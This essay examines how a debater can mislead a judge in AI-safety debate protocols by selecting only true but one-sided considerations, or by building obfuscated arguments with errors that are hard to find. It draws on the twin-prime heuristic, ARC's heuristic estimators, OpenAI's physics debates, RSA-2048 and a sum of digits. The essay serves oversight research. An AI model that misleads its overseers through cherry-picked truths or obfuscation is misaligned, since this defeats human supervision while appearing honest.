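# Adversarial selection of considerations in debates over defeasible arguments

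## Defeasible arguments, heuristic estimates and debate

A defeasible argument gives good reason to accept a conclusion but can lose its force when a new fact turns up. For example, a doctor might diagnose flu from a fever and a cough, or a prosecutor might argue that a suspect is guilty because the suspect owned the knife. Both arguments may be reasonable given the evidence so far, but a blood test can overturn the diagnosis and an alibi can overturn the case against the suspect.

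Adversarial selection, or cherry-picking, takes advantage of this. Someone who wants a judge to accept a conclusion says only true things, but selects the ones that support it. This matters in AI safety because one proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors is to have two of them argue opposite sides of a question and a human decide who won. A debater could mislead the human without saying anything false.

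### Proofs and defeasible arguments

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an essay on AI's recent mathematical results, djbinder (2026) writes that "once a theorem is proven it stays proven." Each step in a proof follows with certainty from the axioms and earlier steps, so a later discovery can undo the proof only by revealing a mistake in it or a contradiction in the axioms.

A proof that passes a full check is also equally good whether its author was honest or hoping to fool someone. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, released a proof of that hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking proofs. Hardly anyone will read all of it, but Lean checks every step, so people only need to make sure that the theorem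 at the top is the right one.

Defeasible arguments don't have this protection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use pairs of primes to show how much such an argument can achieve and how completely it can fail. A twin prime pair consists of two primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. How many pairs are there below some large number N? The prime number theorem gives the density of single primes: a random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same goes for the number two places further on. Calculating the probability that both are prime is extraordinarily difficult, but if the two events had nothing to do with each other, their probabilities would simply multiply:

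P(x is prime and x+2 is prime) ≈ 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln²N

That gives about N/ln²N twin prime pairs below N. This estimate grows without limit as N grows, so if we also treat the pairs as independent, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1.

This last statement is the twin prime conjecture. The few lines of arithmetic above make a strong case for it, but it remains unproved. 韩 (2026) reported in a September interview, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the statistician Su Weijie had used an OpenAI model to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The previous record, set in 2014, was 246. Su still thought a proof of the conjecture itself, which requires a gap of 2, was a long way off.

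The same argument applied to x and x+1 again predicts N/ln²N pairs of primes, or about 5,200 for N = 1,000,000. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The argument gave probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs, and one simple observation overturns that conclusion.

The same observation affects the twin prime estimate, but far less. For each small prime p, the estimate should be multiplied by the true probability that p divides neither number of the pair, divided by the probability that independence would give. For p = 2 the true probability is 1/2, because x and x+2 are either both odd or both even, while independence gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the estimate doubles. For p = 3 the true probability is 1/3 and independence gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For p = 5 the factor is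 15/16, and the later factors approach 1. Together, the factors raise the estimate by about 30 percent. (For x and x+1 the factor at p = 2 is zero, which is the failure of the last paragraph in another form.) Below one million, the corrected estimate is about 6,900 twin pairs. The actual count is 8,169, and accounting for smaller numbers being prime more often closes nearly all of the remaining gap.

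Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such an estimate can be wrong: chance and defeasibility. As an example of chance, the argument gives an expected count of about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. Four is on the high side, but the probabilities already allow for that kind of luck. Defeasibility means that someone may later notice a connection between the two events. The probabilities don't allow for this, which is how a conclusion with probability 1 can turn out false.

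### The presumption of independence

Both calculations rely on the presumption of independence. If a reasoner knows the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, they estimate the average of the product as the product of the averages, E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y], and revise the estimate if they find a link. The idea is old, and the mathematician Terence Tao stated it in nearly this form in 2012. It is appealing because any other estimate would assume a positive or negative correlation with no reason to choose either.

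The heuristic argument gives a reason why the count of twin primes should come out as it does, unless the primes have some structure that everybody has overlooked. Someone who instead extrapolates from the count up to a million has evidence for the conjecture but no account of why it should be true.

In number theory, the presumption seems to lead to the right answer quite often. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They give the figure little weight because, without a formal standard, nobody can say how easily one could produce equally convincing arguments for false statements.

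The presumption of independence can succeed or fail on similar equations. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The presumption suggests infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. (The smallest solution has d = 422,481.) The presumption also suggests infinitely many solutions for a³ + b³ = c³, but there are none. The argument fails because of a link between solutions that is much harder to see than the fact that every second number is even. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution must arise from smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there can be no large ones, and the probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

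### Heuristic estimators

A proof verifier takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "proved", "disproved" or no verdict. A heuristic estimator would play the corresponding role for defeasible arguments, taking a mathematical quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returning a best guess at X, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). Unlike the verifier, which gives no verdict without a valid proof, the estimator always returns a number, even when it has no arguments. That default estimate is written Ẽ(X). The estimator doesn't look for arguments itself, so the quality of its guesses depends on the arguments that people or other programs supply. In 2024, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) still described it as a "hypothetical algorithm".

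The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- For a constant such as 2 it returns that constant, whatever arguments come with it. (It need not return 4 for the expression 2 × 2 until an argument does the multiplication.)
- It is linear. The estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
- It respects proofs. Anyone who can prove that X is at least 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, no matter what other arguments the estimator receives.
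- An argument that is irrelevant to X leaves the estimate of X alone.
- Repeating an argument, or presenting the arguments in another order, changes nothing.
- It presumes independence. Until some argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that satisfies everything on this list, though the list looks undemanding. They show that one plausible candidate fails. It accepts only proofs that X lies between two bounds, and it returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Suppose A and B each equal 0 or 1, and their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The product AB lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2. It also returns 1/2 for A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1 and the others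 equal 0, so they add up to 1, but the four estimates add up to 2. Presuming that A and B are independent gives an estimate of 1/4 for each product, and these estimates add up to 1.

The estimator takes a set of arguments because a defeasible argument, unlike a valid proof, doesn't settle a question by itself and has to be weighed against others. If Alice gives a reason to think that a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think that it is false, the estimator has to produce one estimate that takes both into account. This is usually not the average of the estimates that the two arguments would give separately. In the twin prime case, the argument from p = 2 multiplies the estimate by 2 and the argument from p = 3 multiplies it by 3/4, so someone who has heard both should multiply by 1.5. Treating the arguments as a set also means that Alice gains nothing by repeating one.

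None of the six properties guarantees that one more valid argument will bring the estimate closer to the truth. Christiano and colleagues left this out deliberately because they think valid arguments can push even an ideal reasoner in the wrong direction. The 2024 paper adds a related principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before it receives an argument, its best guess at its next estimate should be its present estimate. This is reasonable when nobody has picked the argument for its effect, but a debater may have already done the calculation and chosen to present it because of its result.

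### Debate

Debate is a procedure for getting answers from systems with more knowledge than the person asking. Two AI systems, or two people, argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, since doing so helps it win. The hope is that this lets the judge settle disputes they could not settle alone.

For example, suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps, too many for the judge to repeat. The judge asks both for the value at the halfway point. If their values differ, they disagree about something in the first half; if the values match, the disagreement is in the second half. The judge then asks the same question about the disputed half, and after twenty rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check by hand. A debater who lies about the final result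 has to lie about some step, and the halving leads the judge to it.

This depends on every false answer containing a false step that the judge can check. Many questions don't meet this condition. Christiano and colleagues describe a function that gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no apparent pattern or bias towards either. Consider the claim that, for every N above 100, more than one percent of the function's first N values are 1s. If the values behave like coin flips, the chance that the claim fails is less than one in 10²⁷. But a proof would need some structure in the function, and if there is none, the claim is true and has no proof. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is typical of mathematical statements, and that mathematicians rarely encounter it because they choose subjects with enough structure to make proofs possible.

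In other cases a proof exists but is impractically long. The 2024 paper gives the example of counting the primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N when N is one billion. About one in a billion numbers of that size is prime, so the answer should be near 1,000, and one can be quite confident that it lies between 500 and 2,000. Proving even those bounds may require a brute-force search that no computer could finish.

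A debate that allowed only proofs would leave the judge without an answer to questions like these. Interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering its questions, can establish some claims that have no short ordinary proof. But they often need an extraordinarily powerful prover, and none captures reasoning like the prime-pair estimate. Christiano and colleagues care about this mainly because of large neural networks. They expect formal proof to be impossible for complex questions about modern machine learning, so debate would have to allow defeasible arguments to help with those questions.

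### Three ways to mislead a judge

A dishonest debater can state a falsehood, bury an error in a long argument, or state only truths but choose which ones to present. Checking each item works well against falsehoods. Suppose a debater wants to make primes look common just above 10,000 and includes 10,063 in a list of them. The judge divides it by 29, gets exactly 347, and trusts that debater less from then on.

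Errors are harder to catch in long arguments. If one of an argument's 500 steps is wrong and the judge can check only 20 at random, the judge has a 4 percent chance of finding the error. The opposing debater should be able to point to it, but may know only that the conclusion is false, not which step is wrong. Human debaters had this difficulty when they argued over physics questions. Writing the argument in a formal language would remove the problem, because a program could then check all 500 steps.

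Checking each consideration does not protect against a debater who selects which ones to present. For example, Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence gives 2.8 percent, which they revise as they notice further considerations. Ruling out some small solutions lowers the estimate to 2.3 percent. Multiplying any solution through by a constant gives another solution, so the cases are linked, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to 1.4 percent. The numbers on both sides of the equation cluster at the low end of the range where they could meet, which raises it to 1.7 percent. Fourth powers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 5, which raises it to 2.2 percent.

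A debater who wants a low figure can present only the two considerations that lower it and stop at 1.4 percent, while one who wants a high figure can present only the two that raise it and reach about 4.4 percent. Divisors other than 5 give similar corrections, some upward and some downward, so both debaters have more to draw on. The correct figure is zero, because Fermat proved this case. A judge who checked every statement in either presentation would find them all true. The omissions are misleading, and to notice them the judge would have to know what else there was to say, which is what the judge relies on the debaters for. The gap between the two figures can be much larger when there are more terms to choose from, as in a sum of twenty digits.

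The obvious remedy is for the other debater to supply whatever the first one left out. This should work when the missing consideration is decisive, such as the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. It is less clear whether it works when each side has thousands of small considerations and time to present only a few.

If someone builds a good heuristic estimator, a machine will be able to check its arguments from end to end and catch any falsehoods or buried errors. Debaters will still be able to choose which considerations to present. It is therefore unclear whether making arguments checkable protects the judge or only changes the method a dishonest debater has to use.

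## Human debates on physics questions: arguments with a hidden error

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI tested debate on people. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had shown that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations will reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play can require unlimited computing power. The team wanted to know whether the honest debater would still win when the debaters had ordinary limits and one was trying to mislead.

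### The debates

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates held in 2019 in which human experts stood in for advanced AI systems. Two experts who understood a physics problem argued for different answers before a judge who didn't understand it. One defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a worse answer and could use any argument, honest or not.

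The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the cube melts (it stays the same). The team avoided formal mathematics because they were already fairly confident that debate would work there. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

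The first debates had almost no rules. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, were to judge the transcripts. The team then switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable. The dishonest debater would ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject with a new question.

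Barnes and colleagues responded by adding structure. In each round, each debater wrote an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, without seeing the other's. Each then objected to parts of the opposing argument. If a debater disputed an objection, the next round could be about that objection alone. The judge decided the whole debate on its last round, which by then should concern a very narrow point.

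Short claims turned out to be ambiguous. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that any water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, spilling would follow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was attacked. To stop this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater as they were when they made the claim. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. Researchers can copy an AI system like this, but with people they had to approximate it, for instance by rewinding the debate.

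By 2020, debaters also had to give up some of their score to choose which claim to examine next. Elizabeth Barnes explained the idea in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up a little score in each round and win it back on reaching the mistake, while a dishonest debater who keeps examining a sound argument loses score without finding a mistake.

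The team also had to screen the judges. Workers from Positly, another recruitment site, often paid little attention, so the team began requiring judges to answer five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected for careful people who would still find the debates hard. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, an August 2020 call for volunteers, invited outsiders to try to break the rules and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. In newer experiments such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), language models do the debating.

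### An error that neither debater can find

Structure, cross-examination and payments all help an honest debater who knows where the mistake is, but sometimes the debater doesn't know. Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that water would squirt farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

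A year later, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often create this situation deliberately. They called the result an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false and that it must contain an error, but neither can find the error.

Their simplest illustration is a hypothetical debate about whether RSA-2048 is prime. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published.

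The honest debater can show that RSA-2048 isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number N is prime, then 2ᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 can't be prime, though the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run a test of this kind on RSA-2048 in well under a second. The honest argument is the test result and a proof that no prime can fail the test.

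The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, apart from possibly itself.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't tell which, because the dishonest debater chose X to make them about equally plausible. Anyone who could reliably identify the false claim could split its range in two and repeat the process until they found a factor of RSA-2048.

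The smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 is below its square root, and narrowing that range to one number takes 1,024 halvings. If the honest debater guesses at each halving, they will almost certainly end up at a number that isn't a factor. The judge's division will then leave a remainder, so the dishonest debater's last claim will be correct.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version where the dishonest debater divides the whole range into many intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. To be sure of finding one, the honest debater has to search every interval, while the dishonest debater only has to write "no factor" next to each. In the 2018 theory, a debate could follow a single path through a huge argument, but this advantage disappears if the honest debater has to search the whole argument first.

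The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the primality test, saying that its proof contains an error but that they don't know where. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this would work in practice. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so failing to find an error is evidence for the proof. They are more worried about arguments in physics, where the difference in difficulty is less obvious.

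### What the judge sees

Barnes and Christiano wrote obfuscated arguments for questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument's conclusion depends on many subclaims all being true, and each subclaim sounds like something an honest debater might say. The doubt about the conclusion is spread over so many subclaims that the honest debater can only say that each has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the error without reading every subclaim.

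The honest arguments were long as well. One had about 30 subquestions when less than half of it had been written out. On the lowest-level subquestions, which the judge had to decide, the debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points, with one putting a claim at about 100 percent and the other at 96. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

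In both cases the judge has a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very unlikely to contain an error, and another who says it probably contains one somewhere. Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose a judge thinks a 500-step argument is equally likely to have no wrong steps or exactly one. If the judge checks 20 steps at random and finds no error, the judge should be only 51 percent confident that the argument is sound.

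A handful of errors isn't much easier to find than one. Barnes and colleagues point out that if a debate follows a randomly chosen half of the argument in each round, about half of the remaining errors drop out each time. If an argument starts with eight errors, the part still under debate after three rounds contains one on average. After ten rounds, the debate will almost certainly have reached a correct step.

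An expert might still find the argument suspicious. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument in mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to her because reasoning from energy is usually simpler than reasoning from forces. But her instinct came from solving many problems, and it is hard to prove to a judge who hasn't solved them. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The judge also can't insist that debaters present the reasoning that convinced them, because an honest expert may have used shortcuts that a layperson can't follow and has to construct a longer argument for the debate.

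### Small or robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on debate when a random search through the argument would find a flaw if there were one. This is true when the argument is either small enough to check thoroughly or robust, meaning its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. Suppose the 500-step argument fails only if at least 50 of its steps are wrong. Twenty random checks would then find an error in a failed argument at least 88 percent of the time, so an undecided judge who finds none can become about 90 percent confident in the argument.

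"Small" here is relative to the debaters' computing power, so the argument may still be far too long for a person to read. But debaters that can check the whole argument hardly need an elaborate debate. Each could write out its full argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check it. In complexity theory terms, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose answers come with a proof short enough for a computer to check quickly.

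This is a serious restriction if, as Barnes and Christiano believe, many important decisions can't be justified by small or robust arguments. Experts can be right to feel 90 percent confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could verify. An AI system trained on vast amounts of data may be in this position far more often.

The experimental evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan that they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can hide errors this way. She and her colleagues had written some of these arguments and judged that someone could become good at writing them with practice, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other physicists could spot the errors in the transcripts. The RSA example proves that such arguments can exist, but it is unclear how common they are outside cryptography. Researchers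 have designed new protocols to counter them, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

### Misleading implications

A dishonest debater may not need an error. In the 2019 debates, Barnes and colleagues noticed that the dishonest side often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. The debate tended to go badly when the dishonest debater did this compellingly and the honest debater could only attack. Barnes and Christiano later listed this tactic, which is adversarial selection in an informal debate, as "misleading implications".

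The melting ice cube shows how it could work. A debater who wants the judge to believe that the water level falls could say:

- The air bubble takes up space inside the cube.
- Part of that space is below the waterline.
- When the ice melts, the air escapes.

All three claims are true if the bubble is large enough, and a judge might well conclude that water fills the space and the level drops. The debater leaves out that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. Air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice takes up as much room as the cube did below the surface.

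Under the structured rules, the honest debater had to dispute one of the opponent's claims. Here all three claims are true, so the debater can't honestly dispute any of them. Barnes and Christiano's remedy, which they call a meta-debate, adds a question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can then accept all three claims and argue in the next round that they don't support the conclusion.

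This should work for the ice cube, even if the judge has never heard that floating objects displace their own weight in water. The honest debater can state that fact in a sentence, and it settles the question. If the opponent denies it, the judge could check it with a full glass of water and a kitchen scale.

OpenAI's introduction to debate has a similar example about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. In the interview with Filan, Barnes added the possible answer that the judge can pay for a faster passport service. Each fact may be new to the judge and each changes the advice, so the procedure works as long as the debate doesn't stop too early.

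*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a way to score debates of this kind. A debater earns a point for a reply that appears to defeat the previous argument decisively, and loses two if the opponent then defeats that reply. This rule gives debaters a reason to bring up a missing fact like the passport, but it offers little to a debater whose case consists of many small considerations, none of them decisive.

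*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates a review of the scientific literature with the question of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Suppose there are 100 sound studies, of which 40 found a benefit and 60 found none, and both debaters have read them all. The dishonest debater cites four that found a benefit. The honest debater goes to the meta-debate and cites four that found none. The judge can look up all eight and confirm that both debaters described them correctly. But the judge would have seen the same thing if 96 studies had found a benefit and four had found none.

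The judge needs to know that the split is 60 to 40. The honest debater can say so, but the judge can't confirm it from the eight studies, and the dishonest debater can give another figure or argue about which studies are sound. If both sides accept the same list of 100 studies, the judge can ask for the count in each half and keep dividing a half they disagree on until one study is left. Without such a list, there is no fixed total to divide, and each side can keep saying, correctly, that the other has left something out.

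The wording of the meta-debate question is also a problem. Taken literally, the question is about what the claims in this round support, and four studies that found a benefit do support the view that caffeine helps, so an honest debater would be wrong to deny it. Barnes and Christiano presumably want the debaters to bring in other facts too, since otherwise nobody could explain why the ice-cube argument misleads. But then the judge still has to decide the original question about caffeine from a few short claims.

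The 2019 rules allowed a form of cherry-picking in which a debater could put the same cross-examination question to about ten copies of the opponent and show the judge only the most useful answer. This was a way to expose inconsistency, such as an opponent who kept changing what "the iceberg" meant. But if an honest debater answers clearly nine times out of ten and makes a slip the other time, an opponent who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one slip to quote.

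Psychologists use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. *JANUS* (2026), which studies paltering in language models, cites earlier findings that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers can also change how people interpret the same facts. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models that argued for conspiracy theories using only true claims had 64 percent of the persuasive effect of models without that restriction. They were much less persuasive than models arguing against conspiracy theories, so the restriction did help. An opponent might reduce the effect further, but the experiment didn't include one.

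Debaters who argue for the correct verdict still have some choice over which evidence to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who correctly shows that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance.

### Hidden errors and selected truths

An obfuscated argument contains at least one false step, so a complete check, like the one Lean performs on a proof, would expose it. The three claims about the ice cube are all true, so checking them more thoroughly will only make the judge more certain of them.

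An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the error. More computing power would help by letting them search more of the steps. In the caffeine debate, by contrast, the honest debater has read every study and knows exactly what the opponent left out, but has difficulty getting the judge to give it the right weight. More computing power for the debaters doesn't help with that.

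A length limit makes obfuscation harder but selection easier. An obfuscated argument has to be long, so a judge could defend against it by refusing long arguments, though this would also rule out long honest ones. A debater can mislead through selection in just three sentences, and a strict limit makes this easier because the honest debater has to leave things out too, so an omission no longer looks suspicious.

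Several of the team's rules also depend on there being a falsehood to find. A debater who gives something up to examine an opponent's claims gets nothing back if the claims are all true. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest and to look for evidence that the other had lied or misled them, because this is often much easier than weighing two whole arguments against each other. When a debater misleads only by choosing which facts to present, there is no lie to catch, so the judge has to weigh the arguments unless the other side can produce a decisive missing fact.

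## A sum of twenty digits: choosing which terms to report

In the caffeine debate, there was no agreed list of studies, and the debaters could dispute which ones were sound. With a sum, everyone knows what the terms are, and a machine can prove the value of each one. If a debater can still mislead a judge by choosing which terms to report, vague evidence isn't the cause.

### The sum and its default estimate

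The example comes from the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Take the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120, find the sixth digit after the decimal point in each, and add up these twenty digits. The square root of 101 is 10.0498756…, so the first digit is 5. In order, the digits are:

5, 4, 1, 9, 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 5, 8, 5, 9, 3, 0, 2, 1

They add up to 78.

A judge who hasn't calculated any square roots has no reason to expect one digit more than another. The average of the digits 0 to 9 is 4.5, so the default estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Someone may first have to tell the judge that there are twenty terms and that 4.5 is a sensible guess for each. The estimate is 12 too high, which is an ordinary error, since the standard deviation of a sum of twenty random digits is about 12.8.

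An argument in this example is a proof of one digit. For the square root of 101, it is enough to show that 10.049875² is below 101 and 10.049876² is above it, which takes two multiplications. The estimator then replaces its guess of 4.5 with the proved digit and leaves its other guesses alone:

Ẽ = 90 + (d₁ − 4.5) + (d₂ − 4.5) + …

There is one bracket for each digit d that someone has proved. The first proof moves the estimate from 90 to 90.5, and the second, which shows that the next digit is 4, moves it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is exactly 78. Both papers on heuristic estimators are from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In its summary of the second, *Research update* (2024), ARC presents the digits as a deliberately simple illustration and expects real arguments to be much more complex.

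The estimate moves erratically toward 78 even when the proofs arrive in numerical order, which was not chosen to mislead. It starts at 90 and after seven digits is 77.5, which is almost right. It then climbs, and after sixteen digits it is back at 90. Nine of the twenty proofs, including the first, move the estimate further from 78.

### Reporting only one side

Now suppose a debater wants the judge to think the sum is large. Nine of the digits are above 4.5, and they add up to 60. If the debater proves only these nine, the estimate is 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. A debater who wants a low figure can prove only the other eleven digits, which add up to 18, and the estimate becomes 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. The two estimates are 51 apart, and a program that checked both sets of proofs would find no mistake in either.

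The judge would also be overconfident. After the first debater's nine proofs, the sum can be 78 or less only if the eleven missing digits add up to 18 or less. Eleven random digits do this about once in 3,000 tries, so a judge who treated the missing digits as random would be almost certain that the sum was above 78.

A debater can shift the estimate further by narrowing a digit down than by proving its exact value. Christiano and colleagues mention an argument showing that 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049879². The digit could then be 5, 6, 7 or 8, so the estimator should guess 6.5, which raises the estimate of the sum from 90 to 92. Proving that the digit is exactly 5 would raise it only to 90.5.

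A debater could do this with all twenty digits, proving that each is *at least* as large as it really is and saying nothing about an upper limit. A digit known to be at least 5 could be anything from 5 to 9, so the estimator guesses 7. Even a 3 now helps the case for a large sum, because the average of the digits from 3 to 9 is 6. The estimate becomes 129. An opponent who proves only upper limits can bring it down to 39. (If both do this for every digit, the limits meet and the estimate is 78.)

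The error could be larger still if the estimator generalised from the digits it had seen. The nine high digits average 6.7, which would give a total of 133 for all twenty, while the eleven low ones would give 33. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a reasoner might want to generalise in this way, as an opinion poll does, but they are mainly interested in estimators that don't. ARC still avoids this kind of generalisation, and its 2026 post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* rules out ever assuming that the unexamined part of a system behaves like the examined part.

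This rule protects the judge somewhat, because a few chosen terms can't do much damage. In the caffeine example, 40 of 100 studies found a benefit and the dishonest debater cited four of them. An estimator that treated every unseen study as a coin flip would start at 50 studies with a benefit and move only to 52. However, its estimate would adjust just as slowly to an honest sample. If 16 of 40 randomly chosen studies had found a benefit, a pollster would correctly estimate 40 for the whole set, while this estimator would give 46.

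### Two debaters taking turns

The judge could also let both debaters speak. Suppose they alternate, each proving the remaining digit that helps their side most. The debater who wants a high sum starts with a 9, and the other replies with a 0.

| Turns each | Digit from the "high" debater | Digit from the "low" debater | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 89 |
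| 4 | 8 | 0 | 88 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 86 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 83 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 81 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 80 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 79 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 78 |

This is much better than hearing only one side. After each round, the estimate is at least as close to the truth as it was after the round before. But it reaches the exact total, 78, only when the debaters have proved every digit, and by then the judge could add them up without a debate.

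Stopping early is risky. After four turns each, the judge has seen 40 percent of the digits, but the error has fallen only from 12 to 10. Eight random digits would give about the same error on average. If the question were whether the sum is above 85, a judge who stopped after five turns each would answer incorrectly.

Progress is slow because each side reports its strongest digits first, and these largely cancel out. The sum is below 90 because there are more low digits than high ones and the low ones are more extreme, but the judge can't learn that from seeing a 9 and then a 0. The judge can see the imbalance only when the "high" debater starts to run out of high digits.

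The halving method would settle the dispute faster. The first ten digits add up to 37 and the last ten to 41. If a debater who claims an overall total of 109 is asked for these two sums, at least one of the answers has to be false. After at most five halvings, the dispute is about a single digit.

However, the method works only if the honest debater knows the correct totals. Twenty digits are easy to add, but heuristic arguments are meant for quantities that nobody can calculate in full, such as an average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs to a circuit. There the honest debater doesn't know the total for either half, much like the debater who couldn't say which range contained a factor of RSA-2048.

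### Why a valid argument can make an estimate worse

One might hope for an estimator whose error never grows when it receives another valid argument. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues call this property monotonic improvement. For any quantity X and any new argument π*, it requires that

|Ẽ(X, π*, π₁, …, πₙ) − X| ≤ |Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) − X|

They left it off their list of properties, and an example with three terms shows why. Let A, B and C each be either +1 or −1, with no reason to expect one value more than the other. The default estimate of A + B + C is 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, and the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof increased the error from 1 to 2.

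The estimator had no obvious alternative. Its estimate for A has to be 1, because there is a proof that A is 1. The proof has nothing to do with B or C, so their estimates should stay at 0. The estimate of a sum has to equal the sum of the estimates, which gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. To avoid the mistake, the estimator would have to break one of these rules or already have information about B and C.

This is only a nuisance when nobody is choosing the arguments. If someone reveals one of the three terms at random, the estimate gets worse in a quarter of cases and better in the rest, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. But a debater who can see all three terms can find a misleading one whenever they aren't all the same, which is three quarters of the time. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually succeed.

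### How the error grows with the number of terms

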